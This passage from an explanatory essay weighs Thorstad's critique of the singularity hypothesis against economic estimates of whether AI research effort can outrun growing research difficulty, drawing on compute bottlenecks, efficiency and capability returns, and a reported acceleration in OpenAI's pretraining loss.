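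Ord also notes that models of software efficiency, strictly speaking, describe an explosion of AI labour, not of intelligence. He treats them as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he and Thorstad agree that modelling an intelligence explosion itself remains an important gap.

### The "weak" singularity hypothesis

In the interview with Haimes, Thorstad complained about people who defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis. He says they predict that AI will keep improving until it reaches artificial general intelligence, but insist they never said growth would accelerate or that AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this "an entirely different claim" and accuses them of using the word "weak" to "backpedal". He also says they cite nobody for their definition, while his own three-part definition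 follows the editors of a 2012 anthology on the subject.

Thorstad did not name the people he had in mind. The charge of retreating from the strong claim doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini and Davidson well, because they still defend it. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, and has considerably stronger arguments for it and less compelling objections against it. But they also offer evidence and a mathematical model in support of strong growth assumptions, and conclude that both versions deserve serious attention.

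The term "weak singularity" isn't new either. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses it for machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and uses "strong singularity" for machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. But Thorstad is right that Chalmers and Bostrom claimed much more than a weak singularity.

Some defenders have openly narrowed the claim. According to the abstract of a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but it is credible that recursive self-improvement could bring safety-relevant changes in a short time. This may be a retreat, but it is a reasonable response to criticism, and the narrower claim needs its own answer.

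Thorstad gives the beginnings of an answer in the paper. He says that attempts to argue for existential risk from AI without the singularity hypothesis are "in general to be commended", but that they face extra hurdles. If powerful AI emerges more slowly, rivals have more time to compete with it and society has more time to react. If it is less powerful, someone has to show how it could cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing such a catastrophe. And if the threat is further away, there is less reason to act on it now.

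Ord's paper helps defenders of the weak version address the problem of time. Suppose that recursive self-improvement made AI progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of progress at the human pace. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by what now takes two and a half years, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. The weak version could therefore be nearly as worrying as Kirk-Giannini and Davidson say. But faster progress doesn't explain how the resulting AI could cause a catastrophe, so Thorstad's demand for such an explanation still stands.

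Thorstad also told Haimes that "there are counter models", mentioning Epoch AI and people at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, but said he more often gets other kinds of response. Much of what people send him is blog posts, forum posts and chats, so he would like his opponents to submit their work to peer review, or at least to write papers. That is a fair reason not to answer every comment, but Erdil and Besiroglu's work is a full paper, and when Sevilla raised it, Thorstad left the matter to economists. In these exchanges he does not say which assumption in the growth model he thinks is wrong, or what value of gamma, lambda or beta he would use instead.

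## Evidence on whether research effort can outrun the difficulty

Chips are Thorstad's clearest example of falling research productivity, but they also provide the figure most favourable to his critics. Between 1971 and 2014, research input rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about 21.5 times. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research input, so r was about 5, far above the 1 that the software-only model requires.

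But this number doesn't carry over to AI software. Chips did little, if any, of the research that improved them, so people had to supply the extra effort.

In a note to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that the chip figure reflects spending on equipment as well as researchers, because Bloom and colleagues measured research input by total spending. Chip makers also had to build new factories to turn each design into a product. When AI researchers multiply on fixed hardware, only labour grows, so the relevant r is lower than it would be if capital grew too. Nobody has worked out how much lower it would be for chips.

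### Measuring r for software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI made an early attempt to measure r for software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). They compared four methods and tried them on US productivity, computer chess and several other areas of software research. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research input, as in the chip calculation. This is accurate only if progress has settled into a steady rate, and it overestimates r if progress is slowing down. The other methods are linear regression and two ways of fitting a growth model that allows for random jumps and fluctuations.

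The estimate for chess is based on Stockfish, an open-source engine that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Software efficiency is measured by how much less computation a later version needs to play as well as an earlier one. The estimated r was about 0.83. Because this is below 1, progress would probably have slowed if AI systems had taken over the work on Stockfish, though the margin of error extends above 1.

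Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that such data can settle little. The research input for chess could be counted as the people working on the leading engines, or as everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, and so it gives a lower r. They also report that often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than the assumption that research input makes no difference. This makes it hard to learn from the record how much a million extra researchers would help.

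Later estimates for AI itself are higher. In 2025, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the survey, and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, using the number of people publishing in each subfield as the research input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several of the published figures, including one that Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used in Forethought's simulations.

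| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies wholly above 1, though that is also the field that matters most here.

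Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, use Ho and Whitfill's averages to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. With lambda at 1.40 and beta at 1.01, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after roughly 17 months.

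A lambda of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, as if they never got in each other's way. Tadepalli's model rules out any value above 1. With the same r but a lambda of 0.75, the tenfold speed-up would take about 30 months, which is still very fast. The example shows that r alone determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly.

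In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the simple method to the leading AI companies. They use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year, which means that software efficiency triples. Growth in research input is an average of the growth in staff, in computing power for experiments and in computing power for running AI researchers, weighted by what companies spend on each. Nobody outside the companies knows the weights, but staff grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input also tripled. The two equal growth rates give an r of 1, the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

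That coincidence means little, because the same paper lists other estimates of annual progress in algorithms: 1.5-fold for small models, 2.5-fold for the largest, and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If research input still triples, these would put r at about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1.

Because this r includes computing power as well as labour, Cunningham and colleagues separately estimate how much research effort rises when AI improves. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. With r at 1 and hardware fixed, progress accelerates if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% a point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, which is below the 15% threshold,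 and the researchers think the staff's figure is very likely too high.

So AI progress was not yet contributing enough to further AI progress for it to accelerate without more people or chips. In the growth model's terms, gamma was a little under 0.6, and acceleration required it to be 1. But the gain per point has been rising, and the threshold depends on r. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, a gain of about 7% per point would be enough, and 9% would already exceed it.

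### Why the estimates are so uncertain

The main problem is that AI companies were buying far more computing power in the same years that their software improved. Chan and colleagues warn that some gains credited to better software may have depended on this growth in hardware. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they don't. Estimates of r from this period are therefore likely to be too high for a loop that runs on fixed hardware, the case the software-only reply addresses.

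Other errors run in the opposite direction. Most estimates count only improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later training and the tools developers build around a model. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to some larger number of mediocre ones, which underestimates the more capable researcher if no number of mediocre researchers can do what one brilliant researcher does.

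Much of what is called software progress may have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models only 3.7 times. If the same is true of the largest models, AI researchers would have to keep finding or making better data, and it would matter a lot whether they could do this without more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering out bad text is probably a one-time gain, but AI could help build the practice tasks used in later training.

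### Experiments need computing power

Researchers in AI usually have to train a model to test a promising idea. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million expert researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs. AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. If the AI researchers had to share the computers that those people use for experiments, most of them might spend most of their time waiting.

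Whether limited computing power would stop acceleration depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If computing power and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more computing power per employee as a result.

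In Whitfill and Wu's basic model, computing power per employee rose by about 2.6% for each 1% fall in the relative price of computing power. This 2.6 is the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by planning their experiments better, and the usual condition for acceleration applies, which is that r is above 1.

The alternative model counts experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at close to their scale became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. This model gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportion.

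In that case, extra AI researchers would soon add nothing. Better algorithms wouldn't help either, because they make experiments and full training runs cheaper by the same factor, so a company could afford no more full-scale experiments than before. Research effort would reach a ceiling, and progress could accelerate only if ideas got easier to find as research advanced, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Thorstad's arguments from bottlenecks and diminishing returns would then combine, since a bottleneck would cap research effort and the capped effort would produce slower progress as ideas got harder to find.

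The data aren't enough to tell which of the two models is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu say that if it changed, their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong.

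Researchers already predict how a large model will behave from tests on small ones. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, they might get around the limit, because each experiment would need less computing power and the same machines could run more of them. Whether predictions from small tests can stay reliable as models grow is an open question.

Companies could also buy or design more hardware. The 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek allows for this by letting several kinds of progress feed one another. Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for acceleration using a matrix of how much a 1% rise in each stock (software, data, chips for training and so on) speeds up the accumulation of every other stock. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

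Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1% rise in software speeds up the accumulation of software by 0.8% and of hardware by 0.3%, and that the same holds for hardware with the roles reversed. Neither could accelerate alone, since 0.8 is below 1. But a 1% rise in both speeds up the accumulation of each by 1.1%, so the combined system has an eigenvalue of 1.1 and both accelerate. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and his co-authors find that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. This feedback between software and hardware helps the researcher-scaling reply if r for software turns out to be slightly too low, but the timetable would be slower because it would again depend on building factories and power stations.

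### Is more efficient AI more capable AI?

Thorstad doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power, and the Epoch index is consistent with this doubt. It rises by about 15 points each time training computing power grows tenfold, so exponential growth in inputs again brings linear gains. But predicting acceleration requires knowing how much each point adds to research effort. If every point adds the same percentage, linear gains on the index can support exponential growth in effort.

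Tadepalli splits AI progress into efficiency, which is how much research output AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The usual growth model merges the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

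With hardware and human staff fixed, AI efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce doesn't grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates.

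Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both values were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli notes that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

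Thorstad is right that efficiency is not enough, but on these figures the likely obstacle is the reverse of the one he describes. AI is quickly learning to do new research tasks, but it may not be getting cheap enough to do them at the scale needed.

The capability figure of 3.45 may be too high, though. It rests on the length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks make up a thin and regular tail of all research work, so that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. At that rate, the human share of the work would shrink by about two-thirds in five months. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI finished with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so the remainder shrank by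 about a quarter. Tadepalli's formula would give capability returns of about 1 at that slower pace. The comparison is rough because companies may take a while to hand over work that AI can already do.

Two omissions also limit the model's bearing on Thorstad's hypothesis. It leaves out computing power for experiments, and it defines capability by the tasks that humans can do, so an AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient. A high capability return means that AI is catching up with human researchers. It is not evidence that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than they are.

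### The break in OpenAI's training record

Estimates of r mostly cover the years before AI did much research. More recent data might show whether progress has begun to accelerate, and in one series it appears to have sped up sharply. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the record, which begins with GPT-3.5, but leaves out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast.

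The improvement in loss clearly sped up, but two straight lines with a bend between them describe a single jump to a faster rate, not a rate that keeps rising, and a few months of data are too few to tell which is happening. Loss also differs from software efficiency, because it falls when a company trains on more chips or better data or has more people working on the problem, as well as when AI contributes ideas. The series doesn't include any of these inputs, so it can't separate the effect of AI research effort from that of more computing power and staff.

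One plausible explanation doesn't require help from AI. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

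OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had risen a hundredfold in six months. Most of this increase probably came too late to cause a break in February, though it may have contributed to the steep fall since. It also makes r harder to estimate from the new trend, because research input was growing much faster than before, and that extra effort could produce faster progress even if r is low.

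Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of how large the gap can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

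An earlier speed-up in capability is easier to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, running comments begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speed-up, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. If so, each company got one large gain from the same discovery rather than from a feedback loop.

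Companies could do a lot to settle the matter by publishing how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make if they doubled only their researchers, only their computing power, or both.
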